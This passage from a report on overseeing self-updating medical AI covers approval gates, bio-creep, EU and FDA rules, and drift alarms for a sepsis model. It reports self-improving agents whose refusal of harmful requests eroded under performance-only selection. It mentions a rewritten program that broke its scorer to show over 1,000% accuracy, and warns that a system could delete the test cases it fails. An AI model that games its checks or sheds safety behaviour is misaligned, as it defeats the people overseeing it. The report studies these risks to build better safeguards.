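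Later systems judged changes by measured gains instead of proof. STOP selects rewrites by their average score over a set of tasks. The average performance of the resulting programs rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5. An average can also rise while performance on one task falls, and the score itself can be wrong. In one case, a rewritten program returned its answers in an unexpected format, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of more than 1,000%.

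The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on benchmarks. Over 80 rounds, it raised its score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. It keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, even those that score lower than their parents, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one later. That makes sense for a search inside a sandbox, but a hospital couldn't treat patients with a version kept mainly because it might lead to better ones. Any system that searches this way needs a second, stricter test before a version goes into use.

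Newer designs go further. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring whole lines of descent. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that produces their changes. This leaves less of the system fixed, which makes a separate gate more important.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for accepting changes that is weaker than proof but stricter than a simple benchmark gain. The system finds a possible change, then tests it separately and accepts it only if the statistical evidence is strong enough. Synthetic numerical experiments show a trade-off between accepting bad changes, missing good ones and running more tests. Like a proof or a benchmark gain, this evidence covers only the stated objective, so safety counts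 only if someone has included it in that objective.

### What happens to safety when only performance is tested

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how safety changes as agents improve themselves, and they call harmful, unintended results "misevolution". In one experiment, which closely resembles a gate that tests only performance, an optimiser revised a coding agent's workflow for 20 rounds, and the researchers kept the version that did best on a coding benchmark. The agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow simply made three attempts at each task and selected one. This looked innocuous, but the selection step tended to favour detailed answers, and for a harmful request the more detailed answer could be the more harmful one.

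Memory had a similar effect. After a coding agent spent three rounds drawing lessons from ordinary software tasks, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In a medical example, an agent with memories of past successes told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. When agents made tools for one task and reused them in a security-sensitive one, they behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average.

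These results show that safety can decline when nobody tests for it. They don't show how often that happens in real use, because Shao and colleagues wrote the medical memories by hand and ran the workflow and coding-memory experiments with one model each. They also didn't test whether a gate with safety cases would have prevented the decline. Later repairs only partly helped. For example, telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

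Later experiments also found that self-made changes can reduce safety. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), attacks on the agents succeeded more often soon after self-evolution began, and no model recovered its initial level of safety, even though all the stored experience came from harmless tasks. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that changed themselves with unchanged copies. The self-changing agents completed more tasks in every comparison except one, but they failed safety tests that the copies passed. Das and colleagues deliberately searched for such failures, so their results don't give a typical failure rate.

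*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that selecting for performance alone tends to remove safety measures, because they often reduce performance somewhat. If so, a gate has to test safety directly, since a change may score well on performance partly because it made the system less safe.

### Adding ethical cases to the protected set

A gate can protect an ethical limit only if at least one test case would reveal a breach. For the limit on withholding treatment, the hospitals could write cases such as these:

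- A patient has a low sepsis score, an order for antibiotics and no clinician's confirmation for cancelling it. The software must leave the order in place.
- The same patient has a clinician's confirmation from 20 minutes ago. The software may cancel the order.
- A patient is allergic to the antibiotic on order. The software must hold the drug and page a clinician within ten minutes.
- Two patients, aged 50 and 85, have the same vital signs, which call for antibiotics at either age. The software must prepare an order for both.

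The second case is included because a version that never cancelled anything would pass the first. Tang and colleagues likewise test each lesson on cases where it should apply and on similar ones where it should not. The fourth case covers orders that the software never prepares, which the hospitals' written condition misses.

SEABench includes four kinds of harm that can help people think of further cases: disclosing more information than a task needs, carrying permissions into the wrong setting, stating guesses as facts, and weakening the requirement for authorisation. For example, a hospital agent might learn to include full medical histories in referrals and then send a patient's history to their employer.

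The gate should run every ethical case each time. If it ran only two of 50 cases, chosen at random, and just one of the 50 would reveal the damage, it would miss the damage 96% of the time. An agent that behaves differently from run to run also needs repeated trials. If it breaches a limit in one run out of ten, a single replay will miss the breach 90% of the time, and 20 replays will miss it about 12% of the time.

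Ethical cases also need their own pass mark. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends separate thresholds for each category of risk instead of one overall score. Tang and colleagues' gate averages the damage over its archived cases, so if one case out of 20 falls from a perfect score to zero, the average damage is only 0.05. That may be acceptable for task performance, but for a hard limit such as unconfirmed withholding, one breach should be enough to reject the change. To test the limit on gaps between patient groups, which no single patient can show, the gate needs a set of past patients for each group, with at least 100 sepsis cases in each.

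The hospitals should keep all these cases out of the training data, or the model may learn the answers without learning the limit. They should also add a case after every incident. When a case goes out of date, for instance because a treatment protocol has changed, clinicians should remove it and record the reason. The system could suggest removals, but letting it carry them out would also let it remove the cases it fails.

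## Approving a long series of updates without slow decline

An admission test that compares each new version with the one it would replace has to tolerate small losses, because few updates improve every measure and small differences are often due to chance. These losses can add up over many updates. In drug trials, statisticians call this problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved, a chain of approvals can end with a drug that is clearly worse than the first. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) apply the idea to medical software, where they consider the risk higher because manufacturers can change software quickly and easily.

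Their definition of an acceptable update uses endpoints, which are the measures of a model's performance, and a margin ε for each. With sensitivity and specificity as the endpoints, a new version f′ is an acceptable update to an old version f if both of these hold:

- m(f′) ≥ m(f) − ε on every endpoint m.
- m(f′) > m(f) on at least one endpoint.

An update is acceptable if no performance measure gets worse by more than the margin and at least one improves. The margin allows an update that loses a little sensitivity but gains a lot of specificity.

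### How acceptable updates add up

Even if each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, the latest version may not be acceptable compared with the first. Suppose the hospitals set a margin of one percentage point, and each monthly retraining of the sepsis model lowers sensitivity by one point and raises specificity by a tenth of a point. Each update stays within the margin, but sensitivity falls further every month.

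| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable update to the previous month's version? | Acceptable update to the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 85.0% | – | – |
| Month 1 | 87% | 85.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Month 2 | 86% | 85.2% | Yes | No |
| Month 12 | 76% | 86.2% | Yes | No |

After a year the model misses 96 of the month's 400 sepsis cases, up from 48, although every update met the definition. The model may still rank patients by risk as well as it did before, but flag slightly fewer of them each month.

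Sensitivity and specificity can also both fall over a series of acceptable updates. With a 5-point margin, an update that lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25 is acceptable, and so is one that raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Together, the two updates lower both endpoints by 1.25 points.

A statistical test slows the decline because an update needs evidence that its loss is within the margin, and one that loses the full margin would seldom pass. Updates with smaller losses pass more easily. Feng and colleagues point out that a series of such updates can occur without bad intentions. A manufacturer might simplify a model to make it cheaper, or train it repeatedly on data that no longer represent its patients.

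### Errors from repeated testing

Comparing every update with the original would prevent this kind of chain, but a bad update could still pass by chance. If twelve bad updates in a row each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. For sixty such updates, one a month for five years, it is 95%.

Stricter tests reduce this risk but also block good updates. Suppose the old and new sepsis models are equally sensitive but disagree on 10% of the month's 400 cases. A test with a 5% error rate would confirm about 94% of the time that the new model's sensitivity is no more than 5 points below the old model's. With an error rate of 1.25%, that drops to 82%. With a 1-point margin, even the 5% test would approve the new model only 16% of the time. The hospitals can't enforce a 1-point margin month by month. They have to pool several months of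 patients or accept a wider margin, which leaves more room for creep.

### Four approval policies

Feng and colleagues compare four automatic policies for deciding on updates:

- The fixed baseline compares each candidate with the original version, with a 5% error rate.
- The reset baseline compares each candidate with the version now in use, also with a 5% error rate.
- BAC, for "bad approval count", compares each candidate with every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals over a period.
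- BABR, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", makes the same comparisons but allows more errors after proven improvements.

BAC counts an approval as bad if the new version is not an acceptable update to every version approved before it. In the sepsis table, the first bad approval is therefore the one in month 2. The policy works as follows:

1. When retraining produces a candidate, the policy gives it a share of an error budget. That share is the highest chance of wrongly approving the candidate that the policy will accept.
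2. The policy tests the candidate against the oldest approved version. It uses only patients seen after the candidate was built, so the candidate cannot have trained on them.
3. If the candidate passes, the policy tests it against the next oldest version, and so on up to the version in use. It stops at the first failure.
4. The policy can test a failed candidate again as more patients arrive, until a preset waiting time runs out. It sets the pass mark so that all these attempts together stay within the candidate's share of the budget. If it approves another version in the meantime, the candidate has to pass a comparison with that one too.
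5. A candidate that passes every comparison goes into use.
6. Once a candidate's tests are far enough in the past, its share returns to the budget.

Steps 2 and 3 are called gate-keeping. The policy can use the candidate's full share for each comparison, however many earlier versions there are. This works because a bad candidate should fail at least one comparison, so the policy can approve it only by getting that comparison wrong. Adding more comparisons cannot make approval more likely.

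Spending and recovering the error budget is called alpha-investing, after α, the usual symbol for a test's error rate. For example, the hospitals might allow an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any 16 consecutive monthly updates. Dividing this equally gives each update an error rate of 1.25%, and the chance of approving at least one of twelve bad updates falls from 46% to about 14%. If the period were unlimited, the policy would use up its budget without recovering any, and eventually it could approve almost nothing.

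BABR raises its limit on expected bad approvals when a manufacturer's updates produce new benchmarks. An approved version becomes a benchmark if tests show that it beats the previous benchmark on at least one endpoint and is no worse on any other. The limit is α × (1 + the number of new benchmarks in the period). With α at 0.2, two new benchmarks raise it from 0.2 to 0.6. A second limit controls mistaken benchmarks. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks instead of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two similar models.

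### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues simulated each policy 50 times per scenario, with a 5-point margin on both endpoints. The table shows sensitivity at the end of the run for the first two scenarios. For the other two, it shows average sensitivity over the run, because those scenarios test how quickly a policy approves good updates. Specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Policy | Updates slowly get worse (final) | Updates improve, then alternate (final) | Retraining on growing data (average) | Large improvements (average) |
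|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Fixed baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Reset baseline | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |
| Approve everything | Uninformative | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |

The reset baseline failed in the first scenario, which the researchers built to produce bio-creep. The baseline approved about nine updates, and sensitivity and specificity each ended roughly seven points lower than they started.

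The fixed baseline failed in the second scenario. After the model had improved by about ten points, this policy kept comparing candidates with the weak original, so it accepted versions that lost much of that gain. It approved about 42 updates, while BAC approved about two.

BAC and BABR avoided both failures, and their caution reduced performance only slightly in these simulations. When the updates came from retraining on more and more data, average sensitivity under BAC was 1.5 points lower than under the reset baseline. Approving every update did much better in that scenario, but only because most of the updates were good, which a hospital could not know beforehand.

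These results prove that both simple policies can fail, but they don't show how often they would, because the researchers invented the series of updates. BAC and BABR also can't limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy deciding on updates in between.

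### How AEGIS decides on an update

AEGIS, the system by Afdideh and colleagues that ran the retraining experiments described earlier, combines a fixed baseline with other checks. It tests every candidate on the same held-out set of patients and goes through the possible decisions in a set order. In the sepsis experiment, the main rules were:

| Order | Decision | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject | Sensitivity is below 0.65, or another safety measure is below its minimum |
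| 2 | Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 0.66 or specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below the first version's 0.723 |
| 3 | Conditional approval | The drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70, or a measure such as fairness is too low |
| 4 | Approve | None of the above applies |

The alarm for the version already in use is independent of these decisions.

AEGIS approved eight of the eleven versions in the sepsis experiment. It conditionally approved another, when data from a second hospital raised the drift score to 0.412, and sent one to clinicians. It rejected the last, whose sensitivity fell to 0.428 after the researchers added 25,000 corrupted records. A simpler system with only the safety minimum would have caught the last version but missed the one approved conditionally and the one sent to clinicians.

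The experiment also exposed two gaps. In round 8, AEGIS approved a version with a sensitivity of 0.697. Under the second row of the table, that version should have gone to clinicians. Afdideh and colleagues attribute the approval to an exception they call gold-standard deferral. In round 9, AEGIS approved a version with a specificity of 0.856, compared with 0.933 for the first version, so the share of patients without sepsis who were flagged had more than doubled, from 6.7% to 14.4%. Sensitivity had risen by ten points, and clinicians might well have welcomed the exchange, but nobody asked them. The comparison with the first version covered only sensitivity, and specificity only had to stay above 0.60. A 5-point margin on both endpoints would have ruled this version out as an update to the first.

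Afdideh and colleagues also tested AEGIS on software that outlines brain tumours on scans, and this experiment shows how bio-creep could arise with real data. They scored how well the software's outlines matched those of experts, from 0 to 1. In this test, AEGIS required each new version to score at least as well as the last one released. By round 7 the released version scored 0.742. The next five versions scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698, and AEGIS rejected them all.

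If AEGIS had tolerated a loss of just over 0.019 per update, it would have approved all five versions. The version from round 8 would have passed and become the new reference, and each later version would have passed against the one before it. The total loss would have been 0.044, more than twice the tolerance, but the final score would still have been above the safety minimum of 0.676. Scores for individual patients varied widely, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

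It is less clear that the five rejections were right. Scores on the fixed test set fell, but scores on the new scans rose from 0.892 in round 7 to 0.931 in round 11. The new scans came from a different mix of pre- and post-surgery patients. If a hospital's patients had changed in this way, AEGIS would have kept the model that worked worse for them.

These experiments test the decision rules, not their clinical value. Afdideh and colleagues call the thresholds illustrative, and their sepsis model used data from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, which clinicians would not have when they need a warning.

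### When the patients change

The guarantees of BAC and BABR depend on the patient population staying the same, or at least on the better of two versions remaining better. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues that broke this assumption, every candidate was worse than the current version on average but better at certain times. BAC approved some candidates during their good periods, and final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% when the original version stayed in place.

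*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) extends the work to changing populations. The method tracks how a range of approval policies, from cautious to optimistic, would have performed, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. It can also abstain, which for the sepsis model would mean giving no score and leaving the assessment to clinicians. In simulations and on real data, the method learned to abstain when performance often dropped and to approve good updates quickly when conditions were stable.

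The method guarantees that the average loss, a measure of prediction error from 0 to 1, stays at or below δ + ε. Here δ is the cost of abstaining and ε is a margin. If the hospitals set the cost of abstaining at 0.10 and the margin at 0.02, the average loss could not exceed 0.12, even if every update were bad. This rests on three assumptions:

- The population changes gradually, so that no candidate's expected loss can jump by more than a known amount compared with recent periods.
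- Each period provides a random sample of patients with correct diagnoses.
- Abstaining has a known, fixed cost.

The assumption about diagnoses is hard to meet for sepsis, because a patient whom the model flags and doctors treat early may never develop the signs that would confirm the diagnosis. The first assumption fails if a laboratory changes its instruments overnight. The guarantee also covers only an average, so it allows some very bad months and a small patient group that does much worse than the rest. Hospitals would still need separate limits for those, and monitoring between updates.

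### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a PCCP gives such a filter a legal form. The FDA published the current edition of its guidance in August 2025. A plan has three parts, which for the sepsis model might look like this:

- The description of modifications lists the permitted changes. Here that would be monthly retraining on the hospitals' own records, with the same inputs and the same purpose.
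- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. This is the place for the margin, the error budget and the versions to compare.
- The impact assessment sets out the expected benefits and risks, such as the risk that retraining helps most patients but harms a small group.

The plan does not cover other changes that retraining might make possible, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new application. If the model learned to recommend antibiotics as well as flag patients, the manufacturer would need a new review. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, principles that American, Canadian and British regulators jointly published in 2023 also require planned changes to stay within the device's original purpose.

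The FDA's guidance is not binding, and Afdideh and colleagues note that it doesn't settle which measures or thresholds should trigger an update or a return to an earlier version. A plan can therefore have all three parts and still allow bio-creep, for instance if its protocol compares each version only with the previous one.

One example of an update under a PCCP is the second version of Fibresolve, software that reads chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes this version, which adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity to the scan used by the first. The first version remains in use for patients without a lung-capacity measurement.

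The plan required the new version to meet the same minimum standards as the original, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The new version also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one. The researchers, whose affiliations include the manufacturer, IMVARIA, ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
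|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily. There is good evidence that it isn't much worse, but only weak evidence that it is better, since the two versions disagreed on only about ten patients. The margin was wide, though. If sensitivity had fallen by 10 percentage points from 41%, the software would have missed about a quarter of the patients it used to detect.

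Whether the plan compares each update with the previous version or the authorised version matters only from the third version on, because for the first update they are the same. If each version could be 10 points worse than the last, only the minimum standards would prevent a long decline. The company had also validated version 1 on the same 300 patients. Reusing them once is reasonable and makes the comparison precise, but after many updates the developers would have learned a good deal about what does well on those particular patients, so BAC requires new ones. Fibresolve is a far simpler case than monthly retraining, because people designed this one change and tested it before release.

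### Substantial modification and agents that adapt

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a system undergoes a "substantial modification", unless the provider recorded the change in advance in the technical documentation. Article 3(23) essentially defines such a modification as an unplanned change that affects the system's intended purpose or its compliance with the Act.

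*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes that retraining should count as a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the system's documentation. A retrained sepsis model with noticeably different sensitivity would then need a new assessment unless the hospitals had planned for the change. If a triage tool is built on another company's language model and that company retrains the model, the tool may begin to rank patients differently even though nobody at the hospital has changed it. The paper would treat this as a substantial modification too.

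Substantial modifications are harder to identify in agents that adapt while they run. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system allows for adaptiveness after deployment, which Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, take to include accumulating memories and adjusting to feedback. The Act does not specify when such adaptation becomes a substantial modification, and as of April 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on changes in behaviour at run time. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

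Part of the difficulty is that both the Act and the approval policies assume distinct versions. A sepsis model that retrains monthly has twelve versions a year, and the hospitals can test each one. An agent that writes itself a note after a conversation has a new version every time, and each note may matter little. Testing each lasting note before the agent keeps it would at least make the drift traceable. It would not solve the legal problem, because the provider would still have to describe in advance what kinds of notes the agent may write. Testing each note against the agent's state just before that note would not prevent bio-creep either, so the agent would also need to be compared regularly with its original state, before it had written any notes.

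Providers of medical AI have some time to work this out. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law adopted in July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices to August 2028, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*.

### The proposed reform of EU device law

Medical software in the EU must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which has its own rules on significant changes but no equivalent of a PCCP. The European Commission proposed adding one in December 2025. The proposal was still going through the European Parliament in late August 2026.

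*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* welcomes the addition but calls it a partial solution. A plan could cover only changes that the manufacturer can predict when applying, which excludes open-ended learning from new data. The paper adds that, judging by the American experience, how flexible a plan is in practice depends on what the regulator will accept. The proposal also includes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies and regulators could test adaptive systems together, but these are temporary and limited to individual projects.

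Another part of the proposal could matter more for the sepsis model. Devices that a health institution makes and uses itself are already exempt from the usual outside assessment if no equivalent product is on the market. The Commission would let institutions pass such devices to other hospitals in some circumstances, and keep using them for ten years after a commercial equivalent appears. The paper warns that AI systems could then stay in routine use for long periods without the independent oversight that commercial products receive. A sepsis model that retrains every month would go through 120 versions in ten years, and the hospitals' own approval policy might be the only check on them.

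## Detecting drift in a running model's data and results

Some problems begin only after an update has passed its admission test. To catch them, the hospitals have to monitor the running model for data drift, which is a change since a reference period in the inputs or in how they relate to outcomes.

### What to watch, and how soon it is available

The fastest signals are also the least direct. They can reveal that something has changed, but not whether patients are worse off.

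| What to watch | When the hospitals have it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as ages and laboratory values | The same day | A change in what the same values mean for a patient's risk |
| Outputs, such as the share of patients flagged | The same day | New misses and new needless flags that cancel out |
| The model's confidence | The same day | Confident mistakes |
| Outcomes, from chart reviews | Days or weeks later | Cases that early treatment prevented |
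| Outcomes by patient group | Months later | Sudden harm to a small group, or to a group that nobody listed |

A common measure of change in an input is the population stability index (PSI). Staff sort the values into ranges and compare each range's share in the reference period, q, with its share now, p. The index is the sum of (p − q) × ln(p/q) over all ranges. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), financial firms typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift. Suppose 20% of patients used to have a high level of lactate, a possible sign of sepsis, and now 40% do. The index is 0.196, just below the threshold, even though the share has doubled.

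Performance can also fall without any clear change in the inputs. In a simulation from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. None of the monitors that didn't use outcomes gave a reliable signal.

The hospitals can use the model's confidence to estimate its performance before any outcomes arrive. If the model gives each of ten flagged patients an 80% probability of sepsis, about eight of them should have it. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often sepsis occurs. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points out that a change in how inputs relate to outcomes breaks this match, so the estimate is least reliable during this kind of drift, when the hospitals most need it.

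Outcomes are the best evidence, but the choice of measure matters. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* ran a model of emergency admissions on six years of later data. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who is admitted above a random one who isn't, was 0.860 in training and averaged 0.875 afterwards, but its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Some of that rise was to be expected, because models usually do better on their own training data. But a model can keep ranking patients correctly while its probabilities become too high or too low for everyone, so a hospital that watched only AUROC would have missed the rise in error.

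### The cumulative-sum alarm

A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until the total is too large to ignore. For the sepsis model, the hospitals could apply it to the missed-case rate, which is 100% minus sensitivity:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − b − k), with an alarm when Sₜ exceeds h.

Here xₜ is the missed-case rate in month t and b is the starting rate, 12%. The allowance k, set at 2 points, keeps small variations from adding up. The limit h is 8. The sum never falls below zero, so a run of good months cannot offset a later rise in the missed-case rate.

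The figures in the table don't include random variation. In the second column, the missed-case rate jumps to 17% and stays there. In the other two columns, it rises by one percentage point a month. In the first of these, b is fixed at 12%, and in the other, b is reset at every update to the previous month's rate.

| Month | Sum after a jump to 17% | Sum during a slow decline, b fixed | Sum during a slow decline, b reset |
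|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 (alarm) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | | 10 (alarm) | 0 |

After the jump, the model misses 20 more patients a month than before, so it has missed about 60 extra cases by the time the alarm goes off in month three. If chart reviews take another month, the alarm goes off in month four, after about 80 extra missed cases. The slow decline doesn't set off the alarm until month six, after about 84.

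If the hospitals reset b at every update, the alarm never sounds, because each month is only one point worse than the last and the allowance is two. Bio-creep goes undetected under the reset-baseline approval policy for the same reason. A baseline that never moves has the same weakness as the fixed-baseline policy. If the model improves until it misses only 8% of cases and then slides back to 12%, the sum stays at zero. The hospitals could therefore lower b after a proven improvement but raise it only by a deliberate decision.

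### Allowing for chance and setting the limits

With 400 cases a month, chance typically moves the missed-case rate by about 1.6 points. The jump to 17% would then have about a 20% chance of triggering the alarm by month two, about 60% by month three, and about 95% by month five.

False alarms would be extremely rare with these settings. Even with h lowered to 4, there would be only about one a century. The alarm for the jump would then typically come in month two, after about 40 extra missed cases instead of 60. On these figures, the hospitals should choose the lower limit.

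But the calculation assumes that the true rate stays constant between real changes, that cases are independent and that the hospitals know b exactly. Missed-case rates may vary with the season or with who reviews the charts. The hospitals also have to estimate b, and an estimate from only 100 cases could easily be three points too low. If the true rate were 15% and b were set at 12%, the sum would rise by a point a month and set off an alarm in month nine even though nothing had changed.

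The hospitals can reasonably set k at about half the smallest lasting rise worth acting on, so an allowance of 2 points suits a rise of about 4. They can then replay past months, with and without an added decline, and choose the lowest h that gives a tolerable number of false alarms. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* similarly recommends testing detectors on shifts that have already occurred while a product was in use.

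Hospitals largely have to make these choices themselves. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that American and European regulators stress continued monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues recommend testing monitors on artificially altered inputs before use and recalibrating them at set intervals. But if recalibrating includes resetting b to the latest rate, it will hide a slow decline.

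### Windows, distribution tests and sequential tests

A CUSUM needs a baseline. When the hospitals have none, they can compare recent data with slightly older data. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a stretch of recent results and repeatedly divides it into an older and a newer part, trying many dividing points. It reports a change if the two averages differ by more than

√(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

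The two parts contain n₀ and n₁ results, n is their total, and δ sets how readily ADWIN gives false alarms. When ADWIN detects a change, it discards the older part.

The formula requires a large difference when data are scarce. With 2,400 older sepsis cases, 1,200 newer ones and δ at 0.05, the missed-case rates would have to differ by almost 9 percentage points, so ADWIN would not report the jump to 17% that the CUSUM detects in month three. ADWIN can detect smaller changes in the share of patients flagged because there are more data. With 30,000 older patients and 10,000 newer ones, a difference of just over 3 points is enough. ADWIN loses the original reference when it discards old data, so the hospitals shouldn't rely on it alone to detect slow decline.

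A distribution test compares whole patterns of data rather than single averages, and it doesn't require outcome data. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, applied one to the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They ran the records of earlier and later patients through a classifier and tested whether the two sets of outputs came from the same distribution. The test found no shift when they compared the whole COVID-19 period with earlier data. It did find one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they moved a 14-day window through the records, which shows that a long comparison period can hide a short shift.

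The Toronto results also show why testing for distribution shifts cannot replace measuring outcomes. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which detects heart damage, and the detector found no shift. At another hospital, changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests caused shifts, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Staff could not have predicted which change would matter from the announcement of a new laboratory test.

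Repeated checking adds to the risk of a false alarm, just as repeated approvals add to the risk of accepting a bad update. A sequential test keeps the total risk under control however often the hospitals look. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, built one that works patient by patient:

1. Staff choose a period to monitor and an acceptable chance of a false alarm over that whole period, such as 10%. They also collect a starting sample from a time when the model was working normally.
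2. For each new patient, the test calculates the difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the probability expected from earlier patients.
3. It adds up these differences from every possible starting point to the present and keeps the largest total, positive or negative. This way, nobody has to know when the change began.
4. It simulates many series of patients in which nothing has changed, and sets the limit so that only the permitted share of them has crossed it so far.
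5. An alarm sounds when the real total crosses the limit.

In simulations, the false-alarm rate was above the 10% target when the starting sample was small and approached the target as the sample grew. The guarantee also covers only the chosen period, so the hospitals would have to plan a new one for the following year.

For the sepsis model, a monthly CUSUM is the simplest choice for the missed-case rate. A sequential test is worth the extra work if outcomes arrive continuously or the hospitals have to state their false-alarm rate to a regulator. ADWIN suits daily counts that have no stable baseline, and a distribution test is useful while outcomes are still missing. An alarm from ADWIN or the distribution test should prompt faster chart reviews before anyone concludes that the model has worsened.

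### When a correct warning prevents the outcome

Alarms based on outcomes can mislead when early treatment prevents the event the model predicted. Suppose the sepsis model still flags 352 of 400 true cases, but clinicians now act so quickly that 100 of the flagged patients never develop the signs that would confirm the diagnosis. The records then show 300 cases, of which the model flagged 252 and missed 48. Because the warnings worked, the missed-case rate appears to have risen from 12% to 16%, and the CUSUM raises an alarm in month five. Retraining on these records would make the model worse, since it would learn to classify patients like those 100 as not at risk.

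One remedy is to look only at patients who did not get the extra treatment, because the warning didn't change their outcomes. But clinicians mostly leave low-risk patients untreated, so the model's average performance in this group differs from its performance overall. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues therefore compare patients with similar predicted risks. If the model gives 100 untreated patients a 20% risk, about 20 should have the event, however many others clinicians treated. The method works if either of two assumptions holds:

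- Among patients with the same predicted risk and the same other recorded factors, those whom clinicians treated would have fared no differently without treatment from those whom they left untreated.
- The two groups would have fared differently, but the difference stays constant over time.

The second assumption allows clinicians to act on something the records leave out, such as how ill a patient looks. It fails if they change how much weight they give that impression, as they might if they began to distrust the model. In the worst simulated case, where their behaviour changed at the same time as the patients' risks, the chance of detecting the change fell by 30%.

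Drift is also harder to detect when clinicians trust the model too much. If they treat nearly everyone above a certain predicted risk, hardly any untreated high-risk patients remain to test the model on. In the simulations, a change that mainly affected those patients took much longer to detect. A hospital could randomly withhold the model's recommendation for some patients, but only where that is ethical, which is doubtful for a condition as dangerous as sepsis.

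Retraining also delayed the alarm. After a large simulated change, the median alarm came 80 patients later for a retrained model than for a locked one. After a small change, the alarm sounded less than half the time for the retrained model, because retraining often repaired the model before the test had enough evidence, and an alarm was then no longer needed. Monitoring this way requires the hospitals to use separate patients for retraining and monitoring, which leaves fewer for each.

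Feng and colleagues tried the method on past records of a calculator for nausea after surgery. A locked version set off the alarm in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the change had begun in May. A version that retrained after every ten patients set off no alarm, but its monitoring began only in October 2020, so the two results are not directly comparable.

A follow-up study by Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, asked what a hospital should monitor in the first place. Its example is a model that predicts unplanned readmission, after which clinicians may schedule a follow-up appointment. The researchers compared three conditions:

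- The share of correct predictions, among those of high risk and those of low risk, stays above a minimum for patients overall.
- The same holds within each listed group.
- Predicted risks are not too extreme for any kind of patient.

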